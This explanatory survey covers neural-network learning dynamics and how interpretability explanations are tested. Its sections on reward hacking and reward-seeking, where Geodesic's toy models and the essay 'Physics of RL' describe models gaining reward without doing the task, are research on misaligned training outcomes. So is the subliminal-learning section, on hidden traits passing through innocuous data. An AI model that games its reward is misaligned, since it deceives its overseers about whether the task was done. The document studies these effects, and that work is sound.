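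They then removed the first layer's direct contribution to the output but kept the second layer's inputs unchanged. Accuracy fell by only 0.01 percentage points. The second-layer heads therefore produce the answer, and the first layer matters because of what it passes to them. This shows what the finished circuit does but doesn't explain the sudden drop.

One likely reason for the plateau is that neither half of the circuit is much use alone. The second head needs the token copied by the first, and copying it helps only if the second head uses it. The gradient for each half therefore depends on the strength of the other, as in the two-weight network, where growth was slow and then rapid. The comparison is an analogy, since softmax attention is more complicated than a product of weights.

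Muşat, Pimentel and colleagues (2025), in *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning*, have gone furthest towards a derivation. They used a minimal task and a modified transformer, and found a simple structure in the weights that form the induction head. They proved that training stays within a 19-dimensional part of weight space, so 19 numbers are enough to describe its whole path. In experiments, three of these dimensions accounted for the head's emergence. When they analysed training within those three, they found that the time until the head appears grows with the square of the input length.

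The two-step scheme of Kunin and colleagues covers a related case, a transformer with one attention layer and no softmax that learns to fit a linear relationship from examples in its input. Each head multiplies a value weight, a key weight and a query weight, so a tiny head grows as slowly as a tiny neuron in modular addition. The heads first learn the directions in which the inputs vary most, and the loss drops suddenly with each new direction. Other things being equal, halving the variance along a direction quadruples the minimum wait before the heads learn it. The result shows that attention can learn in sudden steps, but it doesn't explain how an induction head forms, because these heads perform regression and don't copy tokens.

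For language models trained on ordinary text, the abrupt appearance of induction heads is still an observation that no derivation predicts.

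## What updates do to a large model after pretraining

A language model first learns to predict ordinary text in a long stage called pretraining. Developers then fine-tune it on a smaller set of examples, or use reinforcement learning, in which the model generates its own responses and training makes the better ones more likely. This later training is easier to study because researchers can keep the weights from before and after, subtract one set from the other, and compare the two models' activations on the same text.

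### How learning one response changes another

The tangent kernel predicts how a training step on one input changes the output on another. Ren and Sutherland (2024), in *Learning Dynamics of LLM Finetuning*, extend this calculation to language models. For a step on input x with target y, they split the change in the model's log-probabilities on another input x′ into three factors:

change in log π(x′) ≈ −η · A(x′) · K(x′, x) · G(x, y)

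- G is the error signal at the logits, the model's probabilities on x minus the target.
- K is the tangent kernel for the two inputs.
- A converts changes in logits into changes in log-probabilities by subtracting the average change, weighted by the current probabilities.

Suppose a classifier sees a handwritten 4 and gives the labels 4, 9 and 7 probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. Then G is (−0.5, 0.3, 0.2). For a second image, which shows a 9, the classifier gives the same labels probabilities of 0.2, 0.7 and 0.1. If K multiplies every entry of G by 0.4 and the step size is 0.1, training on the 4 changes the second image's logits by 0.02, −0.012 and −0.008. The probability of the label 4 for that image rises from 0.200 to 0.205. Ren and Sutherland saw this effect in a real digit classifier, where training on a 4 raised the probability of the label 4 for images of 9s, and vice versa.

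A language model's response has many tokens, so the formula adds up the effects of all of them. Ren and Sutherland fine-tuned models with 0.4 to 2.8 billion parameters on preferred responses to 5,000 prompts, and tracked the probabilities of other responses during training. Rephrasings of the preferred response became slightly more likely at first, although the model never trained on them, and then less likely. K explains the rise, because the rephrasings resemble the training response. As the model learns that response, G shrinks, so each update raises the rephrasings less. The probabilities of all responses must add up to one, so the rephrasings start to lose probability.

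Shuffled versions of the preferred response, which hardly resemble normal text, became less likely throughout training. But a preferred response to one training prompt kept becoming more likely as an answer to a different prompt. Ren and Sutherland suggest that this could cause some hallucinations, in which a model answers one question with material from another.

These predictions assume that the relative sizes of the kernel's entries stay fairly stable during fine-tuning, which the researchers checked in their experiments. The framework has passed tests on real but small language models. *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* (2025), a thesis that extends the framework to reinforcement learning, describes tests on models of up to 3 billion parameters.

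### Why preference training can lower both probabilities

Direct preference optimisation, or DPO, trains a model on pairs of responses to the same prompt, one preferred and one rejected. Its loss for a pair is

loss = −log σ(β · [log(π(preferred)/π₀(preferred)) − log(π(rejected)/π₀(rejected))])

Here π₀ is the model before DPO, β is a constant, and σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. The loss depends only on the gap between the two responses, so it can fall while both become less likely.

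*On the Sparsity of Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) describes training GPT-2 Medium on 100 pairs of preferred and rejected responses. Over 1,000 passes through the data, the average log-probability of the preferred responses fell from −247 to −308, while the average for the rejected responses fell from −259 to −437. The gap between them widened from 12 to 129.

Ren and Sutherland explain where the lost probability goes by looking at what happens when training pushes down a response that is already unlikely. Suppose there are four possible tokens and training pushes down token D with a step size of 1. Gradient descent on a token's loss subtracts the gradient G from the logits, so pushing the token down adds G.

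| Token | Probability before | Change in logit | Probability after |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.70 | +0.70 | 0.803 |
| B | 0.20 | +0.20 | 0.139 |
| C | 0.09 | +0.09 | 0.056 |
| D | 0.01 | −0.99 | 0.002 |

D's probability was already close to zero, yet B and C together lose nearly 0.1. Every logit except D's rises in proportion to its token's probability, so the most likely token's logit rises most, and that token gains probability while the others lose it. Ren and Sutherland call this the squeezing effect.

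They tested it by tracking the sequence formed by the model's most likely token at each position. During eight passes of DPO, the log-probability of this sequence rose from −113 to −63, while that of almost every other response they tracked fell. The most likely tokens don't necessarily make a good response, and the researchers suggest that this concentration of probability could explain why models sometimes repeat phrases after preference training.

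The four-token example leaves out the upward push on the preferred response. If the two responses were single tokens after the same prompt, and the logits could move independently, the upward push would add the preferred token's one-hot vector minus π to the logits, and the downward push would add π minus the rejected token's one-hot vector. The π terms cancel, so the preferred token's logit rises and the rejected token's falls. The preferred token therefore always becomes more likely. Both responses can become less likely only if they are longer and the pushes carry over unevenly between their many positions. Ren and Sutherland say the effect is more complicated in this case and leave a detailed analysis to future work. *Sharpness-Aware Minimization in Logit Space Efficiently Enhances Direct Preference Optimization* attributes the squeezing effect to errors that grow rapidly along directions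 of high curvature.

If the trouble comes from pushing down very unlikely responses, making the rejected responses more likely first should help. Ren and Sutherland did this by fine-tuning on both responses before running DPO. After four passes of DPO, the resulting model's answers beat the ordinary model's 69% of the time with ChatGPT as the judge and 60% of the time with Claude as the judge. Before DPO, both figures were 47%.

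### Subliminal learning

In 2025, Alex Cloud and colleagues reported that a language model can pick up a preference from data that seems to have nothing to do with it. They called this subliminal learning. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, repeated the experiment with several animals:

1. They told a "teacher" model, Qwen2.5-7B, that it loved a particular animal, then asked it to continue lists of three-digit numbers.
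2. They discarded every answer that contained anything except correctly formatted numbers.
3. They fine-tuned a "student", a fresh copy of the same model, on 10,000 of the remaining answers, without the instruction about the animal.
4. They asked the student about its favourite animal in 50 different ways, 100 times each.

Before training, 8.9% of the answers mentioned a wolf. After training on numbers from a wolf-loving teacher, up to 50.4% did.

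Cloud and colleagues also proved a theorem about a single training step. According to Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, it shows that, under suitable conditions, copying the teacher's outputs moves the student's weights in a direction aligned with the teacher's own change. The core of the argument is short. Let d be the small change in the weights that gave the teacher its trait, and suppose the student still has the weights the teacher started from. On any input, their outputs differ by about J·d, where J is the table of rates at which each output changes with each weight. If the student takes one gradient step to reduce half the squared difference, then

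student's change = η · Jᵀ(J·d)

d · (student's change) = η · ‖J·d‖²

A squared length is never negative, so the student's step can't point away from the teacher's change, whatever the input. If the teacher got its trait from a gradient step on some loss, then to a first approximation, a small enough step by the student can't raise that loss.

A network with three weights shows how this works. The input weight is 0.5, and it feeds a trait output with weight 0.4 and an auxiliary output with weight 0.6. On input 1, the outputs are 0.2 and 0.3. The teacher takes one step of size 0.1 towards a trait output of 1, which raises its input weight to 0.532 and its trait output to 0.234. Its auxiliary output also rises to 0.319 as a side effect. If a student starts from the original weights and learns only to match this auxiliary output by gradient flow, its input weight rises to about 0.519. Its trait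 output then rises from 0.200 to 0.207, although it was not trained on the trait output.

A different starting point can reverse the result. If the student's auxiliary weight is −0.6, its auxiliary output starts at −0.3 and has to rise. A step of size 0.1 lowers the input weight to 0.463, and the trait output falls to 0.185. The theorem doesn't apply here, because the difference between the two models' outputs no longer comes only from the teacher's training.

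*Sustained Gradient Alignment Mediates Subliminal Learning in a Multi-Step Setting* (2026) studies subliminal learning in a larger toy model, a digit classifier with three extra outputs that have no meaning. The student learns only to copy the teacher's extra outputs on images of random noise, and is then tested on classifying real digits. The paper extends the analysis from one training step to many, and attributes the effect to gradients that stay aligned during training.

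### Shared starting weights help but are not essential

Early attempts to transfer preferences between independently trained language models mostly failed. These failures were consistent with the theorem, and *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (2026) concluded that shared starting weights were necessary for transfer. But the theorem shows only that they are sufficient under its conditions.

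Tang and colleagues studied the question using Pythia-160M and variants that differ in starting weights, the order of pretraining data, or both. They compared students with controls trained on numbers from models without the preference. The table shows what share of students had a stronger preference than every control, and the typical gain among those students.

| What teacher and student share | Students above every control | Median gain, in percentage points |
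|---|---|---|
| Everything (same model) | 97% | 35.3 |
| Starting weights, but not data order | 47% | 6.0 |
| Data order, but not starting weights | 16% | 1.9 |
| Neither | 19% | 0.8 |

In Pythia, preferences clearly transfer more strongly between models that share starting weights, but they also transfer without them. In the OLMo-1B models, sharing only the starting weights gave a median gain of 2.1 points, no better than the 2.5 points for models that shared neither these nor pretraining data. Preferences also passed between Pythia and OLMo, which have different architectures. The strongest transfers between different Pythia models often required so much training that the student also became worse at predicting ordinary text.

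The transfer may come partly from a simpler signal than expected, the frequency of each number. Tang and colleagues replaced every number in the training data with a random one, drawn according to how often the teacher used each number at the start of its answers. This preserved 40% to 92% of the transfer in Pythia but only 5% to 36% in OLMo. Earlier experiments that shuffled the numbers of larger chat models had removed most of the effect. So the signal lies partly in these frequencies and partly in patterns across the sequence, and the balance depends on the model.

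Tang and colleagues also trained teachers and students from different checkpoints of the same pretraining run. Some checkpoints were good teachers but poor students, and others were the reverse. The product of one number for the teacher and one for the student, corrected for how close the checkpoints were, explained about 95% to 98% of the variation. The one-step theorem predicts the direction of a student's change, but not when in pretraining the abilities to teach and to learn appear.

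### What the student learns inside

Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*, looked for the preference in the activations. They computed one vector, the average difference between the teacher's residual stream with and without its instruction. When they removed this vector from the teacher while it generated numbers, students trained on those numbers acquired almost none of the preference. Fine-tuning gave the student a similar vector, and restoring the student's activations along that vector to their original values removed over half of the preference. Among 16 animals, students generally learned to prefer those whose vectors could steer the original model.

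The update rule and the form of the weight change also matter, although researchers disagree about how much. Nief and colleagues trained students with LoRA and varied the rank of its additions to the weights. For wolves, the effect peaked at rank 32. It disappeared with full fine-tuning, so they concluded that it was an artefact of LoRA. Blank and colleagues found that the effect did not occur under SGD and argued that it needs an adaptive rule such as Adam.

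Both conclusions now look too strong, because a failure at one setting is weak evidence about what is possible at another. Tang and colleagues produced the effect in Pythia-160M with full fine-tuning and plain SGD, using a much higher learning rate than Adam needs. According to *Subliminal Steering* (2026), Lawrence Feng found it at every LoRA rank after adjusting the learning rate and the amount of data.

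The effect can still be fragile. When Nief and colleagues trained the wolf student with Qwen's default system prompt and then tested it without a system prompt, at most 13% of its answers mentioned wolves. For students that had learned to prefer cats or eagles, applying the LoRA weights only at the word "Qwen" in the prompt recovered most of the effect. Training had apparently tied the preference to words that appeared in every example.

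It is also unclear why students need so much data; most experiments use tens of thousands of examples. *Why Subliminal Learning Needs So Much Data* (2026) treats the student's task as recovering the teacher's vector from noisy measurements, and argues that an error barely detectable in a single gradient can dominate the final result. How much data students need may depend on the form of the training signal. When Tang and colleagues trained students on the teacher's full probabilities instead of its sampled tokens, a few hundred distinct texts gave about 90% of the transfer they got from 20,000.

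### Reading a model's fine-tuning from its activations

Comparing a model before and after fine-tuning can also reveal what the model was fine-tuned on to researchers who don't already know. In *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025), researchers ran both versions of a model on 10,000 texts unrelated to the fine-tuning. For each of the first five tokens, they averaged the difference in middle-layer activations across the texts. They converted these averages into likely words, and also added them to the fine-tuned model's activations to see what it would write.

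For a Qwen model that had acquired a preference for cats from training on numbers, the words included "cat", "tiger" and "kitty". Adding the difference turned its joke about a barista and a quantum physicist into a line about "cozy cat coffee". For a model trained on false facts about baking cakes, the words included several forms of "culinary".

The researchers then gave these results to an AI agent and asked it to work out what each model had trained on. They tested 33 fine-tuned models with 1 to 32 billion parameters. The agent identified the general subject more than twice as well as agents that could only chat with the models, and did over 30 times better on specific details.

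However, these were model organisms, which researchers train to have a known peculiarity so that they can test their methods. Their training sets repeat one idea in every example, and the traces seem to come from overfitting to that idea. Removing the average difference made the models worse on their training data but better on unrelated text. Mixing ordinary pretraining text into the fine-tuning data removed most of the trace. The method may work much worse on a commercial model trained on a broad mixture of data, and success on model organisms is weak evidence that an interpretability method is ready for real models.

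### Low-rank updates in reinforcement learning

The change in weights may also have a simple structure. Cai, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *On Predictability of Reinforcement Learning Dynamics for Large Language Models*, subtracted the original weights from those of models that reinforcement learning had made better at reasoning. They used singular value decomposition to split the change in each matrix into rank-one components and kept only the strongest. They then scaled it up to the size of the whole change and added it to the original matrix. Across at least eight models, this recovered over 99% of the reasoning performance on average.

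The strongest component also changed almost linearly during training. By extrapolating it from early checkpoints, the researchers could stop training early and keep more than 96% of the final performance, which made training up to 2.5 times faster. They found neither property in models trained on example responses, whose weights changed 10 to 100 times as much.

Each matrix keeps its own component, so a large model still has hundreds of them, and the result is less simple than "rank one" suggests. Because of the enlargement, the rest of the change wasn't necessarily negligible in size. Some of the weaker components also improved reasoning substantially when the researchers tested them alone, so the strongest one isn't the only one that can produce the improvement. Cai and colleagues show that a compact change is sufficient, but they don't identify what each component reads from the residual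 stream or what computation it alters.

Low-rank updates may not be unique to reinforcement learning. Nief and colleagues found that in subliminal learning with LoRA ranks below 64, the strongest component of each update alone recovered most of the effect. But LoRA limits the rank in advance, whereas Cai and colleagues' result also holds when training can change every weight freely.

### A policy with one logit

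Weight differences show what reinforcement learning changed, but not why it strengthened one strategy and not another. The simplest case is a model that chooses between two strategies. It picks strategy A with probability p = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ), where z is its only adjustable number, and picks B otherwise. If A earns Δ more reward than B, the average reward is pΔ plus a constant, and its gradient with respect to z is p(1 − p)Δ. Following that gradient uphill in infinitely small steps gives

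dz/dt = p(1 − p)Δ

dp/dt = p(1 − p) · dz/dt = p²(1 − p)²Δ

The factor p(1 − p) appears twice because two effects slow growth when p is close to 0 or 1. Training compares strategies by sampling them, so the model learns little when almost every sample uses the same one. A change in the logit also barely changes p in this range. The product p²(1 − p)² is 0.0625 at p = 0.5 but 0.000098 at p = 0.01, so growth is about 640 times slower at p = 0.01.

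| Starting probability of A | Time to reach 0.5, if Δ = 1 |
|---|---|
| 0.1 | 13 |
| 0.01 | 108 |
| 0.001 | 1,013 |

A strategy that is ten times rarer therefore takes roughly ten times as long to become common. The slowdown depends on the update rule. If a rule like Adam moved z at a constant speed, one of the two factors would disappear, and growth at 0.01 would be only about 25 times slower than at 0.5.

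Real training also uses small samples. If the model tries a problem eight times and uses A with probability 0.01 each time, there is a 92% chance that it never uses A. Those attempts then provide no information about A, and whether the model comes to use A often can depend on luck in the first few steps.

### Starting conditions and reward hacking

In 2026, the research group Geodesic published a toy model that extends this calculation to three actions. The gradient for each action's logit is the action's probability times the amount by which its reward exceeds the average. If two actions earn the same reward but one starts out twice as likely, its logit grows twice as fast at first. The group proves that the ratio between the two probabilities increases throughout training.

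The group applies this to reward hacking, in which a model earns reward without doing the task. Suppose honest attempts succeed 80% of the time and a hack always works. If the model starts out equally likely to try either, it learns the hack. If the hack starts out rare enough, the model first learns to do the task honestly, but further training eventually leads to the hack because it earns more. In the two-strategy formula, Δ is 0.2, so a hack that starts at 1% takes 541 units of time to reach 50%, and one that starts at 0.1% takes 5,064. With small samples, the model sometimes learns the hack early even when the hack starts out rare.

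The same equations apply to a model's motives. Suppose a model sometimes reasons about how to help the user and sometimes only about how to get the reward, and both patterns of reasoning produce the same behaviour in training. Both then receive the same reward, so the pattern that starts out more common becomes dominant. In Geodesic's simulations, runs with different dominant patterns looked identical throughout training but behaved differently in new situations.

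Geodesic says these toys don't prove that language models behave this way. It cites one experiment on language models, in which Barzdukas and colleagues (2026) used fine-tuning to create a mixture of reasoning patterns and found that reinforcement learning could then produce similar dynamics. The models were artificial, so it remains unclear how often such a mixture arises in ordinary training.

### When reward-seeking wins

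*Physics of RL*, a 2026 essay, examines when to expect training to produce a reward-seeker, a model that habitually thinks about how to obtain reward and acts accordingly. It builds on the behavioural selection model, which predicts that training strengthens patterns of reasoning that correlate with high reward. In the essay's toy model, each attempt at a task involves either reasoning about how to obtain reward or task-specific skills. Both approaches can improve with practice until they earn full reward.

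On a single task, reward-seeking competes with task-specific skills. It grows while it gets more reward than they do, but it loses this advantage if they reach full reward first. Reward-seeking wins if it starts with an advantage that lasts long enough, or if it improves quickly enough to gain one.

Training on many tasks can change the result, because what the model learns on one task may transfer to others. Suppose the wait on one task is 108 units of time, as it is for a strategy with a starting probability of 1%. If there are 101 similar tasks, and a tenth of each task's push towards reward-seeking carries over to every other, the total push is 1 + 100 × 0.1 = 11 times as strong, and the wait falls to about 10 units. Skills that apply to only one task don't get this extra push. The essay therefore predicts that more varied training makes reward-seeking more likely, and that enough variety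 can make up for a very low starting probability, provided that reward-seeking gives an advantage on average and transfers at least as well as ordinary skills.

Nobody has measured those two conditions in a large training run. The essay mentions that reward-seeking reasoning has appeared in real models without anyone training for it directly, but that doesn't show that varied tasks caused it. The essay also calls several of its model's assumptions unrealistic. One is that getting better at a task in the ordinary way doesn't help a reward-seeker do it, although a reward-seeker would probably use the same skills. According to the essay, existing training runs are too complicated to test the theory on, so it proposes fine-tuning language models in which researchers set the starting probability and the advantage of reward-seeking. They could then check whether reward-seeking spreads at the predicted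 speed, and whether adding tasks lowers the starting probability it needs.

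## How a bottom-up explanation is tested

Most of the explanations described so far have passed some test, but the tests differ greatly in strength. The table lists them roughly from weakest to strongest. (Planted mechanisms test a method, not an explanation of a particular network.)

| Test | What it can rule out | What it cannot rule out |
|---|---|---|
| Plausible examples | Labels that don't fit the texts on which a feature is active | A feature that the network never uses |
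| Ablation and patching | The idea that an influential part is irrelevant | A wrong account of what the part does |
| Resampling everything irrelevant | An account that omits information the network uses | An account with needless detail |
| Adversarial ablation | "Irrelevant" parts that matter in rare combinations | Combinations that the search didn't find |
| Planted mechanisms | A method that misses a known answer | Failure of the method on ordinary networks |
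| Prediction on new inputs | An account that fits only the inputs studied | Another account that makes the same predictions |
| Proof | Accuracy below the proved bound | Failures on inputs outside the proof |

Sample texts are weak evidence because a plausible label is easy to find. Heap and colleagues got good scores even for features of networks with random weights.

### Parts that cancel and parts that back each other up

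Ablation, or removing part of a network, shows whether that part affects the output, but the result can depend on what else researchers remove. Suppose a language model scores the right next word 4 points above a wrong one. In one version, attention head A adds 3 points, head B subtracts 3, and the rest of the network supplies 4. In another version, A and B can each supply all 4 points, and a later layer uses whichever contribution is larger.

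| | Nothing removed | A removed | B removed | Both removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A and B cancel | 4 | 1 | 7 | 4 |
| A and B back each other up | 4 | 4 | 4 | 0 |

A circuit that omits heads whose effects cancel out still passes the usual test, in which researchers ablate everything outside the circuit at once. Removing one head at a time reveals these heads but misses backup heads, which take over only when another head is removed. Testing every combination would find both kinds, but 20 heads already have about a million combinations.

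Removing part of a network can change its output without showing what that part computes. To show that, researchers need an explanation detailed enough to predict which changes to an activation should affect the output and which shouldn't.

### Causal scrubbing

Lawrence Chan and colleagues at Redwood Research, an AI safety group, published a test of this kind in 2022 and called it causal scrubbing. Suppose a network reads two whole numbers and answers whether their sum is odd. The proposed explanation is that unit P represents whether the first number is odd, unit Q represents whether the second is odd, a later unit compares them, and nothing else matters. To test this on the numbers 3 and 8, a researcher would:

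1. Replace P's activation with its value on another input whose first number is odd, such as 7 and 4.
2. Replace Q's activation with its value on another input whose second number is even, such as 5 and 2.
3. Replace every other activation that feeds into the comparison with its value on a random input.

If the explanation is right, the network should still answer "odd". The researcher repeats the replacement for many inputs and compares the loss with that of the intact network. If P also represents the size of the first number and the network uses that information, replacing 3 with 7 will change some answers and the loss will rise. Ablating P would have shown only that the network depends on it.

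However, the test doesn't penalise needless detail. If the explanation were that P represents the exact value of the first number, replacements could come only from inputs that also start with 3, so P would barely change and the explanation would pass. An explanation that treats every detail of every activation as important passes perfectly, because the researcher replaces nothing. A good score therefore means little without some measure of how much the explanation leaves out.

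The test can also miss parts that cancel each other out. Suppose heads A and B contribute 3 and −3 on one text, and 1 and −1 on another. If both replacements come from the same text, the heads still cancel and the score difference stays at 4. If A's comes from the first text and B's from the second, the difference becomes 4 + 3 − 1 = 6, which shows that the heads affect the score.

Random replacements may miss the most damaging combination. Adversarial ablation searches for it, as Bushnaq and colleagues did with their parameter components, but the search may find nothing because it was too weak.

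### Planting the mechanism first

Researchers can also build a network whose mechanism they already know and check whether a method finds it. Tracr, a tool that David Lindner and colleagues released in 2023, translates short programs into the weights of a transformer, so each step of the program has a known place in the network. These weights are much tidier than trained ones. InterpBench, a 2024 benchmark by Rohan Gupta and colleagues, reduces this difference by training its networks. During training, the researchers patch activations from a run on one input into a run on another and penalise the network when the result differs from what the chosen program would give. They also penalise the network when parts outside the intended circuit affect the output.

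According to Bushnaq and colleagues, parameter decomposition can recover known mechanisms in toy models, even when those mechanisms don't correspond to single neurons, heads or layers, or when they act on features in superposition. They add that calling the components it finds in a larger network the true mechanisms assumes that the network has such mechanisms.

When a method is tested on features that researchers planted, failure is more informative than success. Most of the sparse autoencoders that Korznikov and colleagues tested missed over 90% of the planted features. Since those features were known to be present, the fault could only lie with the method or its settings. Success shows only that a method can work, because ordinary training may produce mechanisms unlike any that researchers thought to plant.

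### A microprocessor with every connection known

In *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?* (2017), Eric Jonas and Konrad Kording tested standard neuroscience methods on a computer chip. They simulated the MOS 6502, the processor of the Apple I, with all 3,510 of its transistors and every connection between them. They applied the methods while the simulated chip ran three video games, Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall. Engineers already knew how the chip worked, so Jonas and Kording could check whether the methods produced a correct explanation.

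They removed each transistor in turn and checked which games would still start. Removing any one of 1,565 transistors made no difference, and removing any one of another 1,560 stopped all three games. Removing any one of the other 385 stopped some games but not others. These transistors belong to general-purpose circuits, such as adders, that one game happened to need and another didn't, though a neuroscientist might mistake some of them for "Donkey Kong transistors". The activity of some transistors also tracked the brightness of the last pixel drawn, although their function was not to represent brightness. The methods found real regularities in the data but did not show how the chip processes information.

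Missing data can't explain this failure, because Jonas and Kording had every connection and could record every transistor. The same is true of neural networks, which can also be recorded completely without being explained. The warnings about single removals and correlations apply to them too. For example, a neuron that matters for only one of the tasks tested may do something much more general.

Their results are weaker evidence against methods that make full use of the connections. They deliberately kept to the methods of neuroscience, which were developed for brains whose wiring is mostly unknown. Interpretability researchers can multiply weight matrices along a path, set any activation to any value, and build a mechanism by hand to see if it works. But the chip was easier to analyze in one respect, because engineers designed it in separate modules with stated functions, and a trained network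 may have no such modules.

### Predicting what nobody has tried

An explanation of a network's internals should also predict its behaviour on new inputs. An explanation based on the four-weight network's weights correctly predicts its outputs for negative inputs, but a rule based only on its outputs for positive inputs does not.

A prediction is most convincing when it would be surprising without the explanation. For example, Gao and colleagues predicted from a circuit that their model would close very long nested lists with too few brackets. Successes on ordinary inputs would have been much weaker evidence, because almost any account of a capable model predicts that it will usually be right.

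### Several explanations for one small network

Two explanations can make the same predictions on every input and still disagree about what happens inside. Suppose a network has to output 1 if exactly one of its two inputs is 1, a function called XOR. It has two hidden units:

A = ReLU(x + y)

B = ReLU(2x + 2y − 1)

output = 3A − 2B

| x, y | A | B | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
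| 1, 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 0, 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1, 1 | 2 | 3 | 0 |

One explanation is that A detects whether at least one input is 1, B detects whether both inputs are 1, and the network outputs 1 when A's condition holds and B's doesn't. Here we count any positive value of A as true, but only the highest value of B. If we instead count only the highest value of A as true, and any positive value of B, the units swap roles and the new explanation fits the table equally well.

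Patching can distinguish the original explanation from the swapped one. On the input 1, 0, we give B the value it has on 1, 1, and the output falls from 1 to 3 − 6 = −3. The original explanation predicts a fall, because B now signals that both inputs are 1. The swapped explanation predicts no change, because under it B already signalled that at least one input was 1.

In larger networks, patching often isn't enough. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained a network to compute XOR. The network had two hidden layers of three units each, so it was small enough to search exhaustively. They found 85 circuits that computed XOR perfectly with the rest of the network removed. Each circuit had an average of about 536 consistent interpretations as a set of logic gates, for a total of 45,543 explanations.

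Researchers can also start from an algorithm and look for places in a network that behave like its steps under patching. In one study of XOR, they tried only two of the 56 formulas they had listed but found 159 perfect matches, including some for each of the two. Passing the patching test therefore didn't determine which algorithm the network used or where in the network it was carried out.

Larger networks had more competing explanations. As the hidden layers grew from two units to five, the median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000, and the median number of matches to an algorithm rose from 8 to 3,700. No network had exactly one circuit interpretation. Training a network to compute several functions at once reduced the number of explanations, but the decline levelled off at about four functions.

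The circuit counts probably overstate the disagreement. They treat circuits that differ by a single connection as separate, and the test removes everything outside the circuit at once, so parts that cancel each other out can pass. Stricter ablations might eliminate many of the 85 circuits. The 159 matches are harder to dismiss because they had already passed a causal test.

Méloux and colleagues discuss several replies, including the pragmatic view that an explanation doesn't have to be unique if it lets people predict and control the network. Physicists accept something similar, since the Lagrangian and Hamiltonian versions of classical mechanics describe the world differently but make the same predictions. The pragmatic view works well when the goal is a particular intervention, but less well when someone wants to know how the network will behave in circumstances where the explanations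 predict different behavior.

Another reply is to set stricter criteria for accepting an explanation. Choosing the simplest explanation didn't help in these experiments, because simplicity didn't single out one candidate. A more promising rule would require an explanation to account for every state of the network and to include causal evidence that justifies leaving out each part it omits.

Méloux and colleagues accept that networks this small differ from language models, but argue that anyone who expects the problem to disappear at larger scale should show why. They also trained a network to tell handwritten zeros from ones, with hidden layers of up to 128 units, and found 3,209 valid circuits in its last few layers alone.

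### How an explanation shortens a proof

The most direct way to prove a network's accuracy is to run it on every possible input. This requires no understanding of the network, but it quickly becomes impossible as the number of possible inputs grows. Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) used explanations to shorten such proofs in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*.

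Researchers trained 151 small transformers, each from a different random start, to output the largest of four whole numbers between 0 and 63. Each model had one attention head and no MLP layer. The models were right 99.92% of the time on average, and all used the same mechanism. The head attends more to larger numbers and copies what it attends to. Raising a number by 1 multiplies the attention it gets, relative to the others, by about 3.4.

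The structure of the attention head makes it unnecessary to check most of the 16.8 million possible lists. Because the head takes a weighted average, whether the right answer scores higher than a particular wrong one depends on the sign of a sum with one term for each number in the list. Suppose the terms for the list 50, 20, 7, 30 are 10, −3, −1 and −2, which add up to 4. The simpler lists 50, 20, 20, 30 and 50, 7, 7, 30 then have sums of 2 and 6. The original sum is the average of these two, so if the model is right on both simpler lists, it must be right on the original.

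The proof therefore only has to check lists with at most three different numbers. The order of the numbers has a small effect, so the proof assumes the worst order. Even shorter proofs use the fact that attention depends almost entirely on the size of the number receiving it. They group all numbers well below the largest and assume the worst case for the group.

| Method of proof | Arithmetic operations | Guaranteed accuracy |
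|---|---|---|
| Run every list | 140 trillion | 99.92% |
| Check lists with at most three different numbers | 34 million | 95.3% |
| Also group the small numbers | 2 million | 70.2% |
| The same, with a cruder way of combining worst cases | 2 million | 34.9% |

Each proof guarantees a lower limit on the models' accuracy, which is 99.92% regardless of the proof. Shorter proofs give weaker guarantees because every simplification requires another pessimistic assumption. Gross and colleagues found this trade-off across all 102 methods of proof they tried.

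The last two rows of the table show how much depends on handling worst cases well. Suppose one term is 10 in case 1 and 0 in case 2, and another is −8 in case 1 and 2 in case 2. Their sum is 2 in both cases, but adding their separate minimums, 0 and −8, gives −8. The better method avoids this by moving the second term's average for each case into the first term before taking minimums.

The guarantees also reflect how faithful the explanation is. Some proofs assume that attention depends only on the size of the number. For proofs of the same length, the guarantee tended to be stronger for models that came closer to meeting this assumption. A compact proof tests an explanation more severely than an ablation does, because it replaces whatever the explanation omits with the worst possible values, while an ablation uses average or random ones.

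This strictness is also the method's main weakness. If a network has 100 unexplained errors of 0.1 each with random signs, they typically add up to about 1, but a proof has to allow for the worst case, which is 10. When Gross and colleagues separately simplified each of the matrices that determine the attention scores, the worst-case error became so large that the proof guaranteed nothing. They suspect there is often no short explanation for why small errors don't build up across a network. Their models had only one layer, and the proofs didn't lead to any new discoveries about the models.

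### Estimating the average output without sampling

One way around the problem is to give up the guarantee and estimate the typical effect of the errors. The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a nonprofit that helped fund the work on compact proofs, takes this approach. Its researchers try to predict a network's average output from its weights, and judge the prediction against the usual method of running the network on random inputs and averaging the results.

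For a single unit, this is easy. Suppose its weights are 3 and 4, and its two inputs are independent random numbers from a bell curve (a Gaussian distribution) with mean 0 and variance 1. Its total then also follows a bell curve, with variance 3² + 4² = 25 and standard deviation σ = 5. The average output of a ReLU on such a total is

σ/√(2π) ≈ 1.99

Sampling would need around 21,000 random inputs to get typically within 1% of this figure.

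Deeper layers are harder because the outputs of ReLU units don't follow a bell curve, and units that share inputs are correlated. Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*, describe the activations with cumulants. The first-order cumulants are the averages, and the second-order ones are the variances and covariances. Higher orders measure departures from a bell curve, for which they are all zero. The method works through the network one layer at a time:

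1. Start with the cumulants of the inputs.
2. At each weight matrix, use the weights to calculate the cumulants of the totals.
3. At each nonlinearity, approximate the function with polynomials and estimate the cumulants of the activations.
4. At the output, report the first-order cumulant, which is the estimated average.

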